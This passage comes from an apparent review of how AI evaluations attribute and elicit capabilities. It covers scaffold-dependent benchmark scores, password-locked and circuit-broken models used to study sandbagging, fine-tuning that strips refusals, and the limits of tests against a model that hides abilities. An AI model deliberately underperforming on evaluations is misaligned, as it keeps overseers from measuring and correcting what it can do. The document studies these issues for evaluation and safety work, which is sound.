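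Starace's largest gaps are compatible with METR's null result. METR compared mature scaffolds on mostly technical tasks, and a model that can type commands can do most things in any of those scaffolds. I expect larger effects when one scaffold lacks something the task requires.

The clearest case of that is a benchmark in which the scaffold decides how much the model can remember.

### One model, two ARC-AGI-3 scores

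ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model reached that score only with a setup called the provider adapter. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for the standard setup.

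In the standard harness, the model carries only its own written notes from one move to the next. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI built for its own models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a fuller set of results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, covering six levels of reasoning effort in each harness.

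| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum adds 45 points in the standard harness but less than one point with the adapter. The adapter scores are so close to 100% that they leave almost no room for a difference to appear, so an evaluator who saw only those scores might wrongly conclude that reasoning effort hardly matters. At maximum effort, the adapter run cost $17,332, compared with $26,098 for the standard harness, so higher spending does not explain the adapter's higher scores.

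Changing the harness moved GPT-6 Astra's best score by 37 points. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, so changing the model moved the score by about 55 points, provided ARC Prize ran the two models under the same conditions. The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is therefore half right. The 7.8% is itself open to dispute. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes it to the loss of the model's reasoning after each action, and reports OpenAI's reply that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model.

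ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels because they measure different things. The standard harness compares models on equal terms, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. The adapter setup is closer to what a paying customer gets, so its score is probably the better guide to risk.

### Isolating a single skill

Replacing one model with another changes all its skills at once. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) designed *TasteVal* to measure only how well a model chooses experiments in AI research and draws conclusions from the results. They split the work between two agents. The model under test, the Researcher, describes experiments in words. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The Researcher never sees the code, and two monitoring models check the messages in each direction to keep both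 agents in their roles.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked through the same Coder with the same 40 hours on one specialised chip. The Coder was not told whether it was working for a person or a model. The score is the best expert's computing time divided by the time the Researcher needs to reach the same result, so a Researcher that needs 10 hours where the best expert needed 20 scores 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its score covers only seven of the eight tasks because it refused one, which Jaffe and Sherburn treated as missing data.

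A split like this could distort the skill it isolates, since a researcher who can't look at the code may miss things. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs as a single agent. It scored 0.80 alone and 0.84 with the split. They detected no difference, but the interval around the ratio is wide enough to include a moderate one. The scores also hold only for this Coder. A Claude Coder might suit Claude Researchers better than others, and rerunning the tasks with a different Coder would test that. The design also can't show whether Opus 5.5 acquired its skill in pretraining or fine-tuning.

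### How the comparisons go wrong

Base models are especially easy to underrate, because they may be able to solve a task and still fail to answer in the required form. The K2-Horizon checkpoints had a milder form of this problem, and finished models can have it too. Kapoor and colleagues analysed the logs of failed tasks on two benchmarks and found that the final answer broke an explicit instruction more than 60% of the time. In METR's comparison of coding tools, the scoring program rejected some correct answers because they contained an extra space or line break, and METR rescored them. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model learned to find software flaws through fine-tuning has to separate format failures from a lack of skill, even though a format failure still matters to a user who needs a working agent.

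Tuning a scaffold to one model creates a similar bias. Developers usually adjust prompts and tools until their current model does well, then test an older or rival model with the same scaffold. METR suspected this bias in its own 2024 study, in which it developed most techniques on GPT-4 and then transferred them to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The gap between the models might have been smaller if METR had put equal effort into both.

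Leaked test tasks can shift credit to the base model, if it remembers the answers from the training data, or to the scaffold, if the agent uses the scaffold's internet access to find them. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents located a benchmark's answers on the web. They also discarded a scaffold because its prompt contained real examples from the test. Starace used questions with public answers and did not carry out a planned check on questions with secret answers. A model that has memorised an answer needs less help from its scaffold, so leaks could have hidden part of the scaffold's effect in that experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret to avoid leaks, so outsiders can't repeat their experiment.

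Even the component that is supposed to stay fixed may change. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice while keeping its name, and that some resellers serve compressed versions by default. Two runs a month apart can therefore use different models with the same name.

### Effects that do not add up

The components may still interact in an experiment with none of these faults. *FINDER* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that answer hard questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The weights stay frozen, but the agent learns from 100 practice questions by writing lessons into a playbook that it reads later. The playbook's three sections cover how to find sources, verify a candidate answer and decide when to stop. With the playbook, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score rose from 26.3% to 45.6% on 630 new questions. Li and colleagues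 then deleted the lessons from one or two sections at a time.

| Lessons deleted | Measured loss, in points | Sum of the separate losses |
|---|---|---|
| Find | 3.66 | |
| Verify | 2.54 | |
| Decide | 2.86 | |
| Find and Verify | 2.70 | 6.20 |
| Find and Decide | 5.24 | 6.52 |
| Verify and Decide | 5.40 | 5.40 |

The losses from deleting Verify and Decide separately add up exactly to the loss from deleting both. The losses for Find and Verify are far from adding up, and deleting both sections hurt less than deleting Find alone. Taken literally, this means the Verify lessons help an agent that also has the Find lessons and slightly harm one that doesn't. The other model in the experiment, GPT-OSS-120B, showed the same pattern, losing 1.91 points without Find and 1.27 without both. However, Li and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and for Qwen the difference between deleting Find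 and deleting both is six questions out of 630. The interaction is plausible, but chance could account for a good part of it.

The deletions also leave most of the gain unexplained. With two of the three sections empty, Qwen still scored at least 40%, about 14 points more than without a playbook. Every version kept the playbook's fixed introduction, which contains general advice about searching. Li and colleagues did not test the introduction on its own.

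### Too few runs to assign credit

Small samples more directly limited the experiments in *From Intent to Improvement* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes an agent that searches an online repository for datasets to train a model on. A Planner turns the request into a search plan, an Engineer carries it out, and a Critic checks the candidates. The researchers first removed parts of the agent and scored the quality of its search results from 0 to 1 over 200 requests. Removing the Critic lowered the score by 0.149 and removing the Planner lowered it by 0.086, but removing both lowered it by only 0.121. The researchers' explanation was that without a plan, the Engineer falls back on a broad default search, which makes the unchecked results more likely to contain something useful.

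They then tested whether the same parts of the agent matter for its final purpose, a better-trained model. They fine-tuned three base models in mathematics, code and medicine on the datasets that each reduced version of the agent had found. Removing the Critic had the largest effect, lowering accuracy by an average of 1.85 points over the nine combinations of model and field, with a standard error of 1.36. Two standard errors on either side give a range from a loss of about 4.6 points to a gain of about 0.9, so the experiment can't establish that the Critic helps the trained model at all, although the Critic had a large effect on the search results.

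Chen and colleagues rightly conclude that the training experiment can rank complete search systems but cannot show how much each part of a system contributes. The complete agent beat its nearest competitor by 3.06 points, and the effects of single parts are smaller than that. If the spread stayed the same, they would have needed around 20 combinations instead of nine for a loss of 1.85 points to reach two standard errors. Every combination requires more fine-tuning, so greater precision soon takes a lot of compute, and experiments that repeat pretraining need far more.

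More attempts at the same tasks don't necessarily solve this. In TasteVal, most of the uncertainty came from differences between the eight tasks, so repeating each task would have narrowed the interval only a little.

### Reproducing a gain in a frozen model

Removing a component shows whether a gain depends on it, but not whether the component is enough to produce the gain. *GOALPOST* (Zou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests both, using small world models rather than language models. These models predict how a scene will change after an action. In the main task, the system plans how to push an object to a target position. A planner proposes many action sequences, the model predicts the outcome of each, and the planner picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal.

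Unlike most models, these systems keep changing their weights after training. After each stretch of movement, the system compares its predictions with what happened and adjusts the weights slightly. These adjustments raised the success rate from 34.1% to 59.6%. The obvious explanation is that they made the model better at telling good actions from bad ones.

Zou and colleagues split the change in the predictions into two parts. For each candidate action sequence a:

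change(a) = adjusted prediction(a) − frozen prediction(a)

shift = the average of change(a) over 64 candidates

remainder(a) = change(a) − shift

The shift moves all predictions by the same amount, so it can't improve the model's sense of how one action differs from another. Its effect is the same as moving the goal:

distance(prediction + shift, goal) = distance(prediction, goal − shift)

The researchers then added the shift to the frozen model's predictions, which raised its success rate to 58.0% and recovered 94% of the gain. When they removed the shift from the adjusted model's predictions, its success rate fell to 33.5%, no better than the frozen model's without the shift. Random shifts of the same size did not help, and reversing the shift made the planner worse. In this task, then, nearly all the gain comes from re-aiming the planner.

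The two tests can give conflicting results. With a different rule for adjusting the weights and another world model, adding the shift recovered 105% of a 9.1-point gain, but removing it still left a 9.4-point gain. Either the shift or the rest of the change was enough to produce the gain by itself. Recovering 94% of a gain with one part of a change does not mean that part deserves 94% of the credit, because the rest might also recover most of the gain by itself.

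The result applies only to planners that choose actions by their predicted distance from a goal, but evaluators of language models could use the same design. For example, they could have an older and a newer model write plans for the same tasks, then swap the plans. If each model then performed about as well as the other had before the swap, better planning would account for most of the difference between them.

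### What an evaluation report has to state

Readers can check an attribution only if they can reconstruct both sides of the comparison. For that, the report has to state:

- the exact weights on each side, the dates of the runs, and whether the provider could have changed the model in between;
- every other difference between the two sides, including prompts, tools and reasoning settings;
- how much work the evaluators put into adapting the scaffold to each model;
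- the token budget, the number of attempts, and whether scores were still rising when the budget ran out;
- where the tasks came from, who could have seen them, and how the evaluators looked for leaked answers;
- how many attempts crashed or broke a formatting rule, with the score both including and excluding them;
- a margin of error for the difference itself, which takes into account that other tasks might have given another result;
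- the effect of removing components together as well as separately, if the report divides credit among them.

Outsiders could check most of this from complete logs, and Kapoor and colleagues published theirs. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often can't publish their logs, because a log of a successful attack also shows readers how to carry it out. In those cases, someone who has access to the logs but did not run the evaluation has to check them.

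## The gap between measured and reachable performance

Even a careful evaluation can report a score far below what someone else will get from the same model. In 2024, a model succeeded on 5% of the tests involving buffer overflows, a common type of memory error, in Meta's cybersecurity benchmark CyberSecEval 2. Researchers at Google's Project Zero then built a better scaffold, called Project Naptime. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) reports that the same model, using this scaffold, succeeded on 71% of the tests in a single attempt and on all of them in several attempts. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that GPT-4o had reached at most 40% on a set of hacking challenges before a research team raised its score to 92% in five weeks.

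The elicitation gap is the best performance reachable with a stated amount of effort, minus the measured score. For an actor a with a budget B:

gap(a, B) = max s(e) − s₀, taken over every e in E(a, B)

Here s₀ is the measured success rate, E(a, B) is the set of ways actor a could use or modify the model within budget B, and s(e) is the success rate of each way e. The budget includes tokens, money, time and skilled labour. In the buffer-overflow example, the gap is at least 66 points for someone with the new scaffold and one attempt, and 95 points for someone who can keep trying.

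The gap is undefined until the evaluator specifies an actor and a budget. A customer who can only send prompts has fewer options than a thief who has the weights and can fine-tune them. An actor with an unlimited budget could train a new, better model, and the gap would no longer describe the old one. The gap can be negative if the evaluator used methods that exceed the actor's budget.

### What a failed test proves

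One verified success shows that a system can do a task, provided it didn't copy a leaked answer. In an example from *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026), a single confirmed case of a model giving usable help with a chemical weapon may justify restricting access, even if nobody knows how often it would happen. A failure, however, shows only that the methods the evaluators tried did not work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that tests can't yet rule out a given harmful capability.

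Failures still count for something, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows how to work out how much. Let q₁ be the probability that the test procedure succeeds if the model has the ability, and q₀ the probability that it appears to succeed if the model lacks it, perhaps through a scoring error. By Bayes' rule, a failure changes the odds that the model has the ability as follows:

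odds after = odds before × (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Suppose the odds start out even and q₀ is zero. If the procedure would bring out a real ability 90% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the model has it from 50% to about 9%. If the procedure would work only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to about 47%.

Petrov and Volkov's own agents show how low q₁ can be. In a large hacking contest, their best agent solved five of 62 challenges, while another team's solved 20. About two thirds of the challenges required interaction with external machines, which Petrov and Volkov's scaffold was not designed for. Failures on those challenges were very weak evidence about the model's ability. Repeating the attempts would not have helped much, because every attempt would have had the same limitation.

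To estimate q₁, evaluators need a positive control, meaning a model they already know has the ability. They can then check how often their procedure finds the ability.

### Hiding an ability and trying to recover it

Researchers can make a positive control by deliberately hiding an ability in a model. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the strong performance by fine-tuning without the password. They knew how much there was to recover because they could measure the model's score with the password.

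The main experiments used models with about seven billion weights and four tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. On the tasks that required long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because each answer gives the model so little to learn from. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

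Fine-tuning did not always work so well:

- When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that weaker model but remained below its own hidden level, however many demonstrations it received.
- On the code-explanation task, even high-quality reference answers left a large gap. Answers from the strong version of the same model closed it, so the likely problem was that the locked model could not imitate the reference answers well.
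- Without demonstrations, RL could often recover the ability from scores alone, but only if the locked model sometimes gave a correct answer. In mathematics, the imitated model was so weak that there was little success for RL to reinforce.

Poor demonstrations are a practical problem for evaluators of advanced models, because there may be nobody who can demonstrate the task well. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, which weakens any conclusion drawn from a low score.

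The password locks may also have been unusually easy to remove, because Greenblatt and colleagues added most of them by fine-tuning after pretraining. In a toy experiment with very small models, locks built in from the start of training took two to four times as much data to remove. Abilities that are hidden for natural reasons may depend on context in more complicated ways than password-locked ones do. Fine-tuning of this kind also can't measure what a model would gain from tools, a scaffold, or a fine-tuning run large enough to teach it something new.

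Later work makes it less clear which method works best. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared several methods on versions of the Mistral model. Some were password-locked, and others were "circuit-broken", meaning that training had disrupted the internal processing behind the ability. The table gives accuracy after each recovery attempt.

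| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruction-tuned | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| The paper's own change to the weights | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

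No method came first on all four models. Giving five worked examples did best on the locked base model, but on the circuit-broken model it recovered less than half as much as writing the start of the answer. Fine-tuning was much less effective on the locked models than the 2024 results suggest, and its results varied widely between runs. The paper's own method came within about six points of the best result on every model, but an evaluator who relied on any one of the other four methods would have badly underestimated at least one model, which is a good reason to try several methods and report the best result. Prompting's strong results on the locked models may be due more to the locks than to the prompting, since Greenblatt and colleagues had warned that they had not designed theirs to resist clever prompts.

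There is less evidence for larger models. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, password-locked a 35-billion-parameter model and found that further training still undid the lock. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) studied the gap that opens when someone removes a model's refusals. It multiplied how often a model answered dangerous questions by its accuracy on harmless questions from related fields. The gap widened with model size in both families it tested, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5. This makes sense because larger models have more knowledge for their refusals to conceal. However, two families with fairly simple safeguards can't establish a general rule.

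### A named attacker with a named budget

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers tried to estimate the worst that anyone could do with the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the assumed attacker in unusual detail, as a technically skilled team with good RL infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers simulated this attacker by fine-tuning the 120-billion-parameter version separately for biology and for cybersecurity.

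Scores on the biology tests rose substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and became better at using a web browser. It still scored below OpenAI's o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it led by a point. After cybersecurity training, the score on professional-level hacking challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and none of the models tested could complete a cyber range without hints. The original model had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing rarely helped.

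Wallace and colleagues also tried imitating successful attempts and searching among possible actions, but neither added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Whether an attacker can make that many attempts depends on the target. Someone searching public source code for flaws can fail hundreds of times in private, but someone trying to break into a live system risks being noticed.

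The study's estimate is still a lower bound on what the attacker it describes could achieve. The training data were fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The scaffolds were simple, and the researchers did not add back the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. Most of the failures on cyber tasks were general agent failures, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, which a better scaffold might reduce.

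### Bounding people and bounding the model

Wallace and colleagues wanted to know what people could do with a model. A developer may also need to know what the model itself might do in deployment, where new situations could bring out behaviour that the tests did not. Evaluators use similar techniques to answer both questions, but they have to make different assumptions for each.

A test team can set an upper bound on human misuse by acting as the attackers. The bound holds if the team has at least as much skill, labour, money and access to the model as real attackers, and if methods stay the same. Outsiders can judge the first condition fairly well because it is a comparison of resources. A developer that keeps its weights private can repeat the tests when better scaffolds appear, and restrict access if the scores rise. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer restrict access,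 and no test team can represent everyone who will work on the model in later years.

A bound on the model's own behaviour is harder to justify. The evaluator has to think of reasons the model might do worse in the test than in deployment, then rule each one out or show that elicitation would remove it. If the evaluator relies on fine-tuning, the same underperformance has to occur during training, since training can't correct something that never happens. The training signal also has to penalise it, which requires people who can recognise or demonstrate better work, and there have to be enough examples for the training to succeed. Human demonstrations may not be enough if the model does best with strategies that people wouldn't use, because learning to copy people could then lower its score.

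*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* considers missed abilities a greater concern for autonomous systems than for misuse. Evaluators of misuse risk need to find only the abilities that people could bring out, but an autonomous system might use abilities that no evaluator found. Deliberate underperformance would make abilities even harder to find. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) concludes that behavioural tests give no upper bound on a model's ability unless the model cooperates.

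### How much effort is enough

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that evaluators should put in about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would. But it finds "no clear boundary" where they should stop, because they can always improve performance further. To be safe, evaluators could put in more effort than any likely attacker, but the paper considers this probably too conservative and a poor use of resources.

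Steven Adler, who formerly led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI according to Lawfare's author page, wants a firmer minimum for testing. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he argues that every leading company should fine-tune its models for the dangerous task in question and test the result, because otherwise companies underestimate the risk. When he wrote, only OpenAI had committed to this, and he found limited evidence that it was following through. One reader replied that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet on release day, because people keep building better scaffolds. Adler largely agreed, but noted that companies sometimes have specialised versions of their own and don't seem to test those either.

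The experiments support part of Adler's case. A little fine-tuning takes few resources and can recover a lot of performance, so there is little excuse for leaving it out. The case for a very large fine-tuning run is weaker, at least for a model that has already had extensive agent training, since the gpt-oss researchers gained little in cybersecurity from theirs. The case for a large run is strongest just before a developer publishes a model's weights, because there will be no later chance to correct a low estimate.

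Some proposals base the elicitation effort on the attacker being modelled. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recommends that evaluators choose a type of attacker and register the matching elicitation methods before they see any results. This would stop them from choosing a weak attacker after a worrying score. They would also give the model hints about steps that the attacker already knows how to do, so that it doesn't fail on those steps. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers also ties elicitation to the abilities of likely misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company only half marks for listing its methods without making that connection.

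Petrov and Volkov prefer to pay outsiders to find what evaluators missed. They offered $7,500 in prizes for AI agents in a contest of 20 hacking challenges, which they chose so that their own agent would solve about half. Their agent solved 14, and four of the seven contest entries solved 19. One of the teams that solved 19 had spent about 500 hours on its scaffold and another had spent 17, but the challenges were probably too easy to show how much the extra work helped. Bounties are harder to use in biology, where sharing a successful method could be dangerous.

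*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer should publish its test result as a lower bound, along with the test conditions, whatever level of effort it chooses. It also argues that the elicitation gap is the strongest case for restricting access, since a developer that can't predict what others will get out of a model has good reason to be cautious about who can use it.

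### Safety margins

Evaluators can also allow for the effort they didn't make. If T is the score at which a model would need stronger protections, they treat it as safely below that level only if:

s₀ + m < T

The safety margin, m, should be at least as large as the elicitation gap for the relevant actor and budget. It has to cover improvements the developer makes before its next evaluation and any that outsiders achieve, especially if they steal the weights. METR ran its 2024 experiments on GPT-4 partly to find out how large such a margin should be.

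METR's work on scaffolds and search added eight points, but a margin that size would often be too small. If T were 50% on the hacking challenges that GPT-4o attempted, its original score of 40% would have passed even with eight points added, yet five weeks later it scored 92%. METR's gain was smaller partly because METR started with a working scaffold and a model that OpenAI had already fine-tuned well, whereas the 40% came from a much less developed setup. METR also expected that substantial further gains were possible. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning service, and most of its tasks were not dangerous. Developers may have left more room for easy improvement on dangerous tasks.

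A margin is therefore more credible after evaluators have dealt with the easy problems. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) divide failures into three kinds:

- **Spurious failures** have a simple fix that would work on almost any task, such as a refusal, a formatting mistake or a software fault. Evaluators fix them, or count the attempt as a success.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. Evaluators try to reduce them on practice tasks, but let them stand in the final test.
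- **Trade-offs** have a fix that helps on one task and may hurt on another, such as checking every step so carefully that the budget runs out. Evaluators can correct these during the test, or make a reasonable attempt on the practice tasks and accept what remains.

The evaluators then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and that their margin is large enough. METR suggests checking these declarations later by asking another team to beat the score. METR called the guidelines informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation with them or tested whether failures divide in this way.

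Developers also express margins in months, or in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Google DeepMind describes such a buffer as a way to give developers time to prepare protections before a model reaches the threshold. Estimates by Davidson and colleagues suggest that a compute buffer would need to be large, because many of the techniques they studied improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would.

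Margins become harder to maintain as models improve. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers might justify the claim that a system is safe, says that inability can be a strong argument when the margin is large. GPT-2, for example, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe with any scaffold. But the paper predicts that the argument will fail for systems that can automate half of all cognitive work, because they would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. Tests also stop giving an upper estimate once models pass nearly all of them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours on METR's tasks, with an upper confidence limit of 60 hours. The upper limit was so high because there were few tasks left that the model couldn't do. The developer then needs harder tests, or has to assume that the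 model has the ability and show that its safeguards would prevent the harm.

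## Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it

Two models can both score zero on a dangerous task yet need very different amounts of work to succeed at it. One may already have nearly everything the task requires, so a little fine-tuning is enough. For example, a single demonstration often restored most of the password-locked models' hidden performance. The other model may lack the skill, so someone would have to teach it through training data or practice tasks.

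If fine-tuning mostly reveals abilities, the base model is already dangerous. Its developer has to test it, protect its weights and decide before pretraining what data to leave out, because controlling the fine-tuning data achieves little when a handful of examples can bring out the ability. If fine-tuning mostly teaches abilities, the example solutions and the RL environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring) are dangerous too, and a stolen base model is less useful without them. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, while an ability that fine-tuning must teach presents a higher and more predictable barrier. Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two cases well, because in both it can start at the same level and improve with more data.

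### How much information the training data added

Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much information a model takes from its fine-tuning data, using a standard link between prediction and compression. If a model assigns probability p to the correct answer, an ideal code based on the model's predictions needs −log₂ p bits to transmit that answer. An answer with a probability of 50% takes one bit, and one with a probability of 99% takes about 0.0145 bits.

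The calculation goes through the fine-tuning examples once, in order, and records the cost of each answer just before the model trains on it. The excess description length (EDL) is the sum of these costs, minus what the same number of new answers would cost with the finished model:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L(θ*)

The sum runs over the n examples, each with a question xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ. The model's weights are θᵢ₋₁ before it trains on example i and θ* at the end of training. ℓ is the number of bits needed to encode an answer, and L(θ*) is the average number needed for a new answer under the final weights.

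Suppose two models each train on 100 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of one bit per answer, and both end up giving the correct answer a probability of 99%, with a loss of 0.0145 bits. The first model makes all its progress in a single jump after ten questions, so its EDL is 10 × (1 − 0.0145), or about 10 bits. The second improves steadily over all 100 questions, and its EDL is about 49 bits. Testing the models before and after training would show no difference between them, but the first needed about a fifth as much information.

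One of the paper's toy models shows how so little information can be enough. If a learner is considering 1,024 equally likely rules that each predict a different answer to an example, seeing the correct answer provides log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits and identifies the rule for every later question. Pretraining may have narrowed the options much further. A base model could reasonably follow "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example is enough to show which kind of reply is correct.

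Teaching looks different in another of the toy models, where a task has many separate parts and the learner can't generalise until it has seen an example of each. With 100 equally common parts and examples in random order, a learner needs about 519 examples on average to see them all. Each new example becomes more valuable as the learner nears full coverage, so the paper treats a rising EDL per example as a sign of teaching. I expect a dangerous task that combines many specialised skills to show this pattern, unless pretraining had already covered most of the parts.

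Memorisation does not inflate EDL. If the answers in the training data are random, the model may memorise them, but it gets no better at predicting new answers, so the expected EDL is zero. Learning a format such as "The answer is" can inflate EDL, because the model's predictions improve quickly for reasons unrelated to the skill. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself.

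A more serious problem for safety work is that EDL is an average over the test questions. A rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of them adds only about π × Δ bits per example, so an evaluator with a broad test set could get a low EDL for a training run that taught the model one rare and very dangerous skill. There is also no set number of bits that separates revealing from teaching, and the result depends on the training algorithm. The paper contains proofs and toy models but leaves experiments on language models to a companion paper, so it provides a way to measure the difference without showing which case is more common.

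### How short the missing instructions can be

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) start from the target score and look for the least information a model needs to reach it. The superficial alignment hypothesis, which dates from 2023, holds that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style of response to use. Supporters and critics argued about different things because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "abilities".

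The paper replaces those words with task complexity, the length of the shortest program P that reaches a target score δ on a task T when it can use a model with weights θ:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, using θ, is at least δ }

The hypothesis then becomes that many difficult tasks have short programs once a pretrained model is available. No method can find the shortest program in general, so the researchers built many programs and kept the shortest one that reached each score. Some programs contained a compressed prompt, some contained compressed examples for fine-tuning the model, and others contained a small set of additional weights. The researchers did not count standard software libraries towards a program's length.

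The main tests used three open models on grade-school mathematics, English-to-French translation, and instruction following. Without any additions, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems.

| Model | Task | Length of the program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B, pretrained | Mathematics | 545 bytes | 72.2% |
| Olmo3 32B, pretrained | Mathematics | 151 kilobytes | 78.4% |
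| Olmo3 7B, pretrained | Mathematics | 625 kilobytes | 67.6%, its best |
| Olmo3 7B, pretrained | Instruction following | 3.1 megabytes | 68.5%, its best |
| SmolLM3 3B, pretrained | Mathematics | 6.2 gigabytes | 58.4%, its best |
| Olmo3 7B and SmolLM3 3B, after all later training | Both | About 1.25 kilobytes | Close to their best |

About half a kilobyte of information raised the largest model's score to 72.2%, which is strong evidence that pretraining had already supplied most of what these problems require. The next six percentage points took about 275 times as much information. This explains much of the earlier disagreement, since supporters had shown that a few examples greatly improve a model's score, and critics had shown that they don't bring it to its best.

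The 6.2-gigabyte result is weaker evidence of a hidden ability. A three-billion-weight model takes up about that much space at the usual precision, so a program of that length could contain a complete replacement for the model.

After the developers' later training, lengthening the program beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference to performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that this training makes strong performance much easier to reach. But both developers had included training data for the same mathematics and instruction-following tests, and the researchers acknowledge that this could explain part of the drop in the program length needed.

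Program length is also an imperfect guide to what an attacker would have to do. The researchers count the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it, and their definition doesn't limit how long the program runs. An expert might need months to find the right 500-byte prompt, and a short program could start an enormous RL run. The 500 bytes could also contain a closely guarded fact. A security assessment would need to estimate the labour, computation and secret knowledge separately.

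### Counting successes over many attempts

Much of the debate about RL relies on a simpler measurement. If a model can solve a problem once in many attempts, then it arguably had the ability before RL made success more frequent. The measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. When the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

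A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has about a 27% chance (0.98⁶⁴) of failing 64 times in a row, so its pass@64 is about 73%.

This calculation applies to one problem at a time. Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves the first in 4% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate is also 2%, but its average pass@64 is only 46%, because more attempts don't help with the second problem. Researchers therefore estimate pass@k for each problem and average the results.

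A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can recognise the successful attempt. Researchers have an answer key, but users normally don't. For some tasks, users can easily check attempts without one, which is one reason repeated sampling suits an attacker who can test code on a private copy of the target. For others, such as laboratory work, checking a single attempt may take weeks. On those tasks, a model that is right once in 64 attempts is much less useful than one that is usually right, even if both have the same pass@64.

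### Do base models catch up?

In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared base models with their RL-trained versions and found that the base models caught up when both had enough attempts. They concluded that RL mainly helps a model find solutions it could already produce. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they used RL to train two Qwen3 base models, with four and eight billion weights, on mathematics. They tested the models on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition.

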